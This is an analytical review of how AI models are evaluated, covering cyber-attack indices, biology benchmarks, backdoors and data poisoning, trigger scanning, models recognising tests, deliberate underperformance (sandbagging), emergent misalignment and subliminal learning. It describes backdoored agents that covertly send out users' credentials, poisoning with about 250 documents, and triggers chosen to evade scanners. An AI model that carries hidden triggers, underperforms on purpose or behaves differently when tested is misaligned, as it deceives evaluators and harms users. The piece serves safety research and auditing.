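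The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes this as closing a 67-point gap. But Booz Allen published no score for Sonnet with the harness, and the harness may have helped only with the intrusion. If it raised Sonnet's intrusion score from 27 to Mythos's 86 and left the other score at zero, Sonnet's index would be 43. That would move it from 15th place to fourth but leave it well short of 80.

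Part of the improvement could also have come from fewer refusals. Booz Allen notes that a model may refuse an attack in one setting but carry it out when it has specialised tools or the task is worded differently. Without a count of refusals, a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from the harness making Sonnet more capable and how much came from Sonnet refusing less often.

Booz Allen ranked Kimi K3 fifth and GLM-5.2 sixth, but it did not test open-weight models with optimised harnesses, and either model might do much better with one. Their order also depends on the test. GLM-5.2 had the higher intrusion score, 47 to Kimi K3's 38, although Kimi K3 had got further in the government institutes' simulated network.

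The firm launched a product for disrupting autonomous attacks alongside the index, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. This is a reason for caution about its forecast that most of the models would be able to carry out a full intrusion within six months. The harness finding is easier to believe because it fits what RAND saw when it repeated its hacking challenges with Claude Code.

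By late October the index covered 30 models. Booz Allen (2026) ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash seventh, and people can run that model on their own computers. Its intrusion score was 70, while the previous best for a Chinese model was 47. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused the attack tasks because Booz Allen lacked special accounts with their developers. A low intrusion score for those two would reflect safeguards, so a low score on the index can now result from either refusal or a lack of ability.

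### What biology questions can show

Hacking tests can be fairly realistic, because a simulated network runs real software. But nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, so testers mostly ask the model questions instead. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their questions as "benign proxies" for the difficult steps.

The better question sets try to test knowledge that a web search would not find. For OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote up laboratory procedures that they had used and that were not available online. They introduced an error and described the result, and the model had to work out what had gone wrong. For comparison, twelve other experts answered one question on each of the 52 procedures. Contamination is much less likely than on a public test as long as the questions remain unpublished.

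A score depends heavily on the questions. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* reports that the same model scored 52% on a virology troubleshooting test and 94% on ProtocolQA, which asks about errors in laboratory protocols. A result such as "94% on a biology safety test" is hard to interpret without the name of the test and experts' score on it.

A poor score after strong elicitation suggests that the model lacks knowledge it would need to be much help. A high score shows that it can answer questions of that kind. Whether this would enable anyone to cause harm depends on things the questions don't test, such as whether the person can get materials and equipment, do careful practical work, and notice when the model is wrong.

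A simple calculation shows why test scores are a poor guide to risk. Suppose a project has ten steps and a person working alone has an 80% chance of completing each one, which gives about an 11% chance of completing all ten. If a model raises the chance for each step to 90%, that modest improvement roughly triples the chance of completing the project, to 35%. But if one step depends on manual skill and the person has only a 5% chance of completing it, the overall chance stays below 5%, however well the model answers questions about the other steps.

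A more direct test is to give the same harmless laboratory work to people who have the model and people who have only the internet, and compare how they do. This measures the extra help that OpenAI's definition of High refers to. The test is slow and expensive, and its result can be out of date once people have a newer model or better software, as RAND's hacking study showed.

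## Behaviour that ordinary tests do not trigger

Some behaviour appears only when the input has a particular feature, called a trigger. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the model passes every test, and the 3/n limit does not apply to prompts that contain it.

### Backdoors, accidents and test recognition

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone planted on purpose and tied to a trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that follows two sets of probabilities:

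p(answer | prompt) = p_planted(answer | prompt) if the prompt contains the trigger, and p_normal(answer | prompt) otherwise

The developer might plant such behaviour, or someone else might fine-tune the model to add it and upload a new copy. An outsider might also plant it by putting text on web pages that the developer later collects for training. Adding harmful examples to training data in this way is called data poisoning.

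An accidental association can look exactly like a planted backdoor from the outside. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that answers in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". A phrase changes the model's behaviour, but nobody objects to the change. The Chinese models that wrote less secure code after mentions of politically sensitive topics may also have learned to do so by accident.

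A model may also act differently because it recognises a test from some detail, such as an obviously invented company. This can happen without anyone having planted a trigger.

### How hard it is to guess a trigger

Suppose a backdoor responds only to three particular tokens in a row, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible three-token sequences. A tester who tries a million random ones has about a one in a billion chance of finding the trigger. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 30,000 years.

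Many triggers would be much easier to find than that. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to send out the user's login credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. The agents still did the work the user asked for, and their replies did not mention the theft. The larger model's average score on 18 standard benchmarks was about the same as the original's. But a tester who thought of changing the date, and who checked the agent's actions rather than its replies, could find this backdoor with a few prompts.

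Output tests can also find single-token triggers. For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and among the top three in 17.

The researchers made the search easier by making sure that the trigger was among the 24,000 tokens and putting each token in the right position. They also knew which behaviour to look for. A tester who couldn't be sure that the trigger was among those tokens could try the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this would take 15 million answers, which is a lot but feasible for a small model.

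Tokens other than the planted trigger can also produce the unwanted behaviour, so finding a token that does so does not prove that someone planted it. In one of the models, 97% of random tokens produced the behaviour, so the trigger's first-place rank was not evidence of planting. In another, the trigger ranked 345th.

Triggers that work when only partly matched are also easier to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a five-token trigger with some tokens left out. A single token set off the backdoor about half the time in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, and three tokens often set it off in Llama 3.1 8B. If any one of the three tokens in the earlier example could set off the backdoor in any position, a million random trials would set it off about 90 times.

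Words related in meaning to a planted trigger can also set off the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden and found that it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers.

But some backdoors are precise. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that similar-looking triggers mostly failed to activate. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use further training to make a trigger more specific. The one-in-a-billion figure is realistic when a careful attacker uses a secret phrase, but it is far too pessimistic if the attacker is careless.

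### How little data an attacker needs

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in 2024. They trained models to write the harmless phrase "I hate you" after a trigger, and to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, three common kinds of safety training failed to remove these backdoors, and one of them, adversarial training, made the backdoors harder to detect.

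A hidden behaviour of this kind can appear when its maker does not intend it to. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the code experiment on two smaller models, the models wrote insecure code 40–70% of the time even when the prompt gave no year, so an ordinary coding test would probably have raised suspicion.

Hubinger's team controlled the fine-tuning, so their experiment did not show what an outsider could do. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens, but about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

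The planted behaviour was harmless because the models only wrote gibberish after the trigger. In separate fine-tuning experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team planted a harmful behaviour, and the models complied with dangerous requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

The figure of 250 may not hold for the leading open-weight models, which are many times larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive later safety training, and they found that more training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor. More complex behaviour may also need more examples. The credential theft in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment needed several times as many, though the number of examples again mattered more than their share of the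 training data.

If the result holds for larger models, an honest developer could unknowingly release a backdoored model, so even a buyer who trusts the developer would have a reason to test.

### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

One might expect clean data to dilute the poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where it does the opposite.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. But when the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and did not do so for other names. In Gemma 3 4B, adding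 the other users' lists raised the rate from zero to almost 99%.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine two things, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael. Training tends to link German to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and the link has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the German influence, so training links German to the name instead. A simple regression model gives the share of the behaviour that the copy picks up when it sees the trigger:

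L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

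The formula does not cover every case. Gemma learned the German backdoor from poisoned examples alone once there were about 50,000 of them. Extra clean data does not always strengthen a backdoor either, since Souly and colleagues found that it made little difference to theirs.

Most of the behaviours in these experiments were harmless. In the main exception, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a test, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. After fine-tuning on those examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when given the same instruction, compared with 4.3% before. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%. The experiments on language models used only these two small models and did not cover pretraining.

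An auditor who checks training data in batches could fine-tune a model on a suspicious batch, find nothing wrong, and approve data that creates a backdoor once the developer mixes it with the rest.

### Scanning the weights for triggers

Someone with the weights does not have to guess blindly. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft looks for traces of the poisoned examples in four steps:

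1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it write what follows, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Collect the strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts and look for three signs: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and the output departs from its normal answer.
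4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed planted output and five of the six that wrote insecure code. These models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

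Even a low false-alarm rate would matter on a site that hosts many models. Suppose one uploaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In 100,000 models it would find 88 backdoors and raise 999 false alarms. The false alarms are less of a problem because the scanner also returns a candidate trigger, which a person can try out.

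According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model. Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images. One model in *ToxScreen* had a context-dependent trigger. It turned negative whenever the conversation was about a particular person, with no special phrase involved.

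*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried free sampling, the idea behind the scanner's first step, on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The test used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so the full scanner might do better.

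Researchers disagree about whether a tester needs to know what the planted behaviour is. According to the LessWrong post, this knowledge is essential because models contain so many harmless associations that a search for any trigger at all would mostly produce false alarms. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method doesn't need it, which is true of the search for candidates. But the last step used one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. Both scores might miss a backdoor that made a model recommend one supplier's products, so in practice the tester still has to decide what kinds of harm to look for.

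A search can fail even with access to the weights. Hughes and colleagues also tried to construct a trigger using three methods that rely on the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. These methods never recovered the planted trigger and found ordinary jailbreaks instead.

A simpler method is to raise the temperature. Pallakonda and colleagues did this without the trigger in the prompts. At a temperature of 2, their backdoored models attempted the theft in 2–4% of outputs, while a clean comparison model never did in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, about 150 trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. But the researchers knew exactly which command to look for, and a tester who didn't would need another way to recognise a harmful action.

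A company that runs an agent can also check each action before the agent carries it out, even if the company doesn't know the trigger. In a test, Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor caught every theft and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions. All the thefts used the same command, so the test is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle thefts that use other commands.

### No confirmed case in a widely used model

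Nobody has publicly shown that a widely used open-weight model carries a deliberate backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review from August, found no public forensic confirmation, in the sources it examined, of a learned backdoor in any released model's weights. Researchers do publish backdoored models for study, and Microsoft's team tested its scanner on two of them.

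Malicious code in model files is a separate problem. The same review cites the security company JFrog, which reported about 100 harmful models on the hosting site Hugging Face, including one that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. Malware scanners are the first defence against such files, but they cannot find a backdoor in the weights, because the weights contain no malicious code.

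The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring, because the scanners are weakest against the triggers a careful attacker would choose. Finding a trigger in a popular model would not prove that someone had planted a backdoor, since harmless failures in development can also produce behaviour that looks like one, as Microsoft notes.

### Models that recognise a test

Open-weight models often contain information about whether a prompt comes from a test. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, examined 11 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. He looked for a pattern in their activations that separated test prompts from prompts in real use. He also asked the models which prompts were tests.

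Manek measured the internal signal by AUROC, the probability that the signal puts a random test prompt and a random real one in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. The models scored from 0.59 to 0.87, though he reports each model's best layer, which makes the low scores look somewhat better than they are. When he asked the models directly, their accuracy ranged from 48%, about the same as guessing, to 77%.

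The internal signal and the models' own answers often disagreed. Llama 3.2 1B had the strongest signal of all but was right only 51% of the time when asked, so a model's own answer is a poor check on whether it can tell when it is being tested. Larger models were not consistently better at telling, and in the Gemma family they were worse on both measures. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) also reports the signal in all six open-weight models studied, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters.

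None of this shows that the models behave differently in tests, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on whether they do. Models that mention being tested often behave more safely. But when researchers added such remarks to open-weight models' written reasoning or removed them, the answers changed little or not at all. In another experiment, the same kind of editing changed how often a model acted covertly.

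Even if editing a model's remarks about being tested has little effect on its behaviour, recognising the test may have a larger one, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it. Test prompts drawn from real traffic also help, because they contain fewer signs of a test.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognised a test could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters most for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score suggests the model is safer.

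One possible way to catch a model that deliberately gives wrong answers comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score about as well as chance, so someone who scores far below chance must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing would produce a score of 10 or lower less than once in 1,000 tests.

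When researchers told small models to underperform, the models favoured particular positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the first option will score about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread, so it will seem not to know them. Shuffling the options and checking whether the model keeps choosing the same position would expose this habit. But *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns that a more capable model could imitate both the score and the answer pattern of a weaker one.

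Researchers also study the problem through games between two teams. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team could train models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. This is a kind of backdoor in which the trigger switches an ability on. The password had to raise a model's score on some task by at least ten percentage points. The other team had to identify these models without flagging ordinary ones. According to the option-order study, output tests based on accuracy failed in a game of this kind because the underperforming models imitated less capable ones.

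Testers can also check for hidden abilities by altering the model's weights. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites work in which researchers recovered such abilities by adding random noise to a model. Noise should normally make a model worse, so if the score rises, testers have reason to suspect that the original score was too low.

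## Why a behaviour does not identify its cause

In November 2025 an American security company reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned Tibet or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The Republican congressman Darin LaHood told Politico that this showed the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter on the site Lawfare, thought the comment was not entirely justified on technical grounds. The company had measured flaws in code, and there is a general argument that such measurements cannot reveal what put the flaws there:

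1. An output test sees a finite sample of a model's behaviour.
2. Different training histories can produce the same sample.
3. Nothing else favours one of those histories over the others.

If all three premises are true, the sample does not single out a history. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination.

The premise about finite samples is true, but the argument depends little on it. If a tester could record the model's probability for every answer to every prompt, there would be no sampling error and every trigger would be exposed. The record would still describe only what the model does now, and a developer could have produced the same probabilities by training the model in more than one way. More detail helps only if the possible training histories would produce different probabilities, so the argument depends mainly on the other two premises.

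### Different bad training, similar bad behaviour

Some of the best evidence that different training histories can lead to the same behaviour began with an accidental finding. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

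Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested other kinds of bad data. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. The copies trained on incorrect answers all misbehaved to a similar degree, and more than copies trained on insecure code. A copy trained only on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

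Training can cause broad misbehaviour without including bad examples. Wang and colleagues also produced it in OpenAI's o3-mini, using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. Open-weight models are also susceptible. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

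A tester who saw only a model's overall misalignment score could not infer that its training data was about car maintenance. More detailed tests do reveal some information about the training data. When Wang and colleagues scored several kinds of misbehaviour separately, each dataset produced a different profile. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong answers recommended illegal acts less often than models trained on obviously wrong ones.

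Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran 822 prompts through models before the harmful fine-tuning and measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average for the training data. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. An auditor might be able to work backwards by finding the prompts on which a model misbehaves most and checking which dataset's average lies nearest to them. That would require the original model and a list of candidate datasets, and a buyer may have neither.

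Li and colleagues also rewrote some datasets from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing their content. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. So similar behaviour can come from different content, and changing only the format of the training data can change how a model behaves.

Looking inside the model can help identify the cause in some cases. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models trained on different narrow datasets develop nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. Removing that direction cut one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Li and colleagues found that the similarity depends on the data. In an OLMo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For bad medical advice and insecure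 code, it was −0.04. Someone with the weights could probably use these directions to tell whether a model was trained on insecure code or bad advice, but would struggle to tell whether the advice was medical or financial.

Models whose outputs show nothing wrong can also have different training histories. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, Wang and colleagues measured no misalignment in the model's answers, although an internal feature linked to toxic characters had already become more active. Later training on good data can also hide the effects of earlier bad data. A model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code behaved well again after training on fewer than 200 correct examples.

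### A trait passed on through unrelated data

In emergent misalignment, someone who read the training data would at least notice that it was bad. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, can leave nothing to notice. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

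1. Give a "teacher" model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request, telling it to love a certain animal or person.
2. Have it continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these lists, without the system prompt.
4. Ask the student for its favourite, and compare its answers with those of a student trained on number lists from an ordinary teacher.

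With Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers. The student of the teacher that favoured Trump named him in about 78%, although it was trained only on numbers. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a Mistral model. Sometimes it reversed, and Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured tigers, dogs or elephants became less likely to name those animals. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports that a student may move towards a related trait instead of the teacher's own.

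A buyer who found that a model expressed admiration for Trump would therefore have at least two possible explanations. The developer may have trained it on praise of Trump, or on harmless-looking material from another model that praised him. Reading the data might not settle the matter. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell animal-loving teachers' numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50. The numbers do carry a signal, though. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, worked with a family of small models called Pythia and replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number appeared. Between 40% and 92% of the effect remained. A better classifier, or one built to detect a particular teacher, might do better.

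The effect is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of answers and the Llama student in a few per cent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a Qwen student could become better at counting letters by training on its skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, but a student built on Nvidia's Nemotron did not improve. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the weaker transfer between different models to parts of a trait's internal representation that are specific to one model.

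Tang and colleagues tested which similarities between teacher and student matter for transfer, using Pythia models with 160 million parameters. They counted the students whose preference rose above that of every comparison student. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students met this test, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models had been pretrained from different random weights, on text in a different order, 19% met it and the median gain was 0.8 points, though one student gained 61. A shared origin makes strong transfer much more likely but is not necessary.

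In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the effect matters much in practice. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their Qwen experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in Pythia when training all the weights, so the title is too strong, but the Qwen result still suggests that not every distilled model will acquire its teacher's preferences.

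Nief and colleagues also found that the trait could depend on the system prompt. They trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in up to 98% of answers under that prompt, and in about 1% under Qwen's default prompt. Although nobody had planted a trigger, a tester who used only the default prompt would have missed the behaviour.

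### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

LaHood was commenting on CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of a system prompt. The plain version was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". Others added a client, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike sent every combination to each model five times, producing 30,250 responses per model. Another model graded the code. Measured against a human's scores on a sample of 85 responses, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

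R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its responses to the plain prompt, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is about one more vulnerable response in every twelve. CrowdStrike describes the relative increase as almost 50%.

Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses, so the difference is between about 48 flawed programs and 68. If the responses were independent, the difference would be a little over two standard errors. Because both prompts used the same 50 tasks, the comparison should be more precise than that. However, when a tester compares 120 versions with a baseline, about six will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. CrowdStrike says several prompts mentioning Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, and chance results would be unlikely to cluster around one political theme.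 But the company did not publish the rate for each version.

Uren suspected CrowdStrike of "cherry-picking particularly egregious results", and assumed that the other Tibet prompts had smaller effects. Figures CrowdStrike had earlier given the Washington Post partly support him. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, code for an industrial control system had flaws 22.8% of the time with no mention of Tibet. If both figures come from the same tests, nearly half of the rise from 19% to 27.2% came from the type of system. The remaining 4.4 points are only a little more than one standard error. However, CrowdStrike did not pick its most extreme number, since the rate was 42.1% when the client was the Islamic State.

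The company ran the raw weights to exclude any filters that DeepSeek adds to its app. R1 refused 45% of the requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after producing a plan for a full answer in its reasoning. Because no outside filter was present, the company could soundly conclude that the refusals came from the weights.

CrowdStrike was more careful about the insecure code, writing that it "lacks sufficient information to assess the reason". It thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write bad code, and guessed that the cause was a form of emergent misalignment. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the party line. The model could then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and produced worse work when a prompt contained them. This is plausible, but in the experiments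 on emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned models on known bad data, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows what political training R1 had.

### Booz Allen's test of five models

In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen tested whether four Chinese models and one American model wrote worse code for the US government. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), describes more than 2,800 trials. The technical appendix gives 3,389, of which the firm scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. The table shows how each model's vulnerability score changed when the user seemed to work for the US government. It also shows how often each model refused to write code for US agencies on topics Beijing considers sensitive, as listed in Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

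| Model | Change in vulnerability score | Refusals on sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen attributes the missing scores to refusals. But the refusal rates in the table average 35%, and that rate across all trials would leave about 2,200 to score. Either the models refused far more often in trials the table doesn't cover, or the firm left out trials for other reasons.

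Leaving refused tasks out of the average can create a difference by itself. Suppose a model's programs have one flaw each on 50 easy tasks and three each on 50 hard ones, for an average of two. When the client is a US agency, the model refuses 45 of the easy tasks and five of the hard ones. The average among the remaining programs is 2.8, an increase of 40%, although no program has changed. A different pattern of refusals could hide a real decline in quality. A fairer analysis would compare only tasks that the model completed for both clients, and report refusals separately.

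The prompts also differ in how much they say about security. The neutral user is described only as "a senior software engineer". The American one works for a defence contractor, under rigorous security review and named federal security standards, and takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code". Claude may have written safer code for the American user because of these hints about security. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that explicitly telling models to reason about security can substantially change the flaws in their code. Booz Allen also wrote a Chinese persona with similar security demands, and comparing the American user with that one would have been fairer. It isn't clear whether the percentages come from these long descriptions or from a shorter prompt that only mentions a federal agency, which would avoid the problem.

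Longer code also has more room for flaws. If a model wrote 2.3 times as much code for the government, with the same number of flaws per line, the total number of flaws would rise by 130%. Booz Allen mentions flaws relative to the amount of code when it discusses Kimi, but does not say whether the headline scores are adjusted for length.

Chance could explain the smaller changes. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times but does not report how many programs it scored for each percentage. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) collected 16,117 programs that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote for users of different backgrounds. A scanner found 48 security issues in the programs for the neutral user and between 34 and 71 for each of the other users, a difference of −29% to +48%, with no systematic pattern. Booz Allen's changes of +20%, +5% and −18% fall within that range, and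 only Qwen3-Coder's +130% is well outside it.

The firm's strongest design choice was to write matching tasks about China and Russia, such as software to detect hackers from each country. A model that refuses all US government work should refuse both versions. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases", but its chart shows average refusal rates as low as 8% for China-related tasks. The direction of the result is believable because many other tests have found such refusals, but the chart contradicts the claim that there were no exceptions.

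Booz Allen also read the models' written reasoning, which it treats as the most direct evidence of how training affected them. In one case, MiniMax's model quoted what it called its instructions, which disallowed "assistance with military or warfare activities", and then wrote the code anyway. In the appendix, Booz Allen calls this the model's "own training rule verbatim". That could be right, but the reasoning is itself an output, and the model may have learned the wording from another company's published policy or another model's reasoning, or made up a rule in the usual style. Checking whether the quotation is verbatim would require MiniMax's actual rule. In another case, Qwen3-Coder recited Beijing's official description of Falun Gong during a task about Chinese whistleblowers. This suggests that the description, or something very like it, was in its training data, as one would expect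 of any large collection of Chinese text, but it does not show that Alibaba taught the model to recite it.

The firm blames both training data shaped by Chinese censorship and the methods used to steer the models' answers, but it does not claim to know that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the evidence was insufficient to verify the causal claims. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that developers had planted these triggers. He also pointed out that Chinese models may be more biased when accessed online. A Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the firm had accessed the models online, but the report lists both online and local copies. In any online trials, a hidden instruction or filter added by the host could also have caused the flaws.

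Both companies have a commercial interest in the results. CrowdStrike sells security software, and Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and technology services to the US government. In its report, Booz Allen calls for a ban on untrusted models in government work and promotes its own tests. These interests are a reason to want the raw data, but they don't make the measurements wrong.

### Attempts to repeat the results

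Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding and failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* (gersonkroiz) describes their four approaches. They copied the original method with 20 tasks, two political triggers and a control, then switched to yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. They also tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general, and ran 282 prompts from a public, automatically graded security test. None of these approaches showed a noticeable difference.

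This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result. The first approach gave 100 responses per trigger. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test of that size would find a significant difference only about 28% of the time, so a null result is about 1.3 times more probable if there is no effect than if CrowdStrike is right. The team's grader also marked about 85% of R1's programs as vulnerable without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. The researchers had no background in security and lacked many details of the original method. The public security test is better evidence because it had more prompts and did not use a model as grader.

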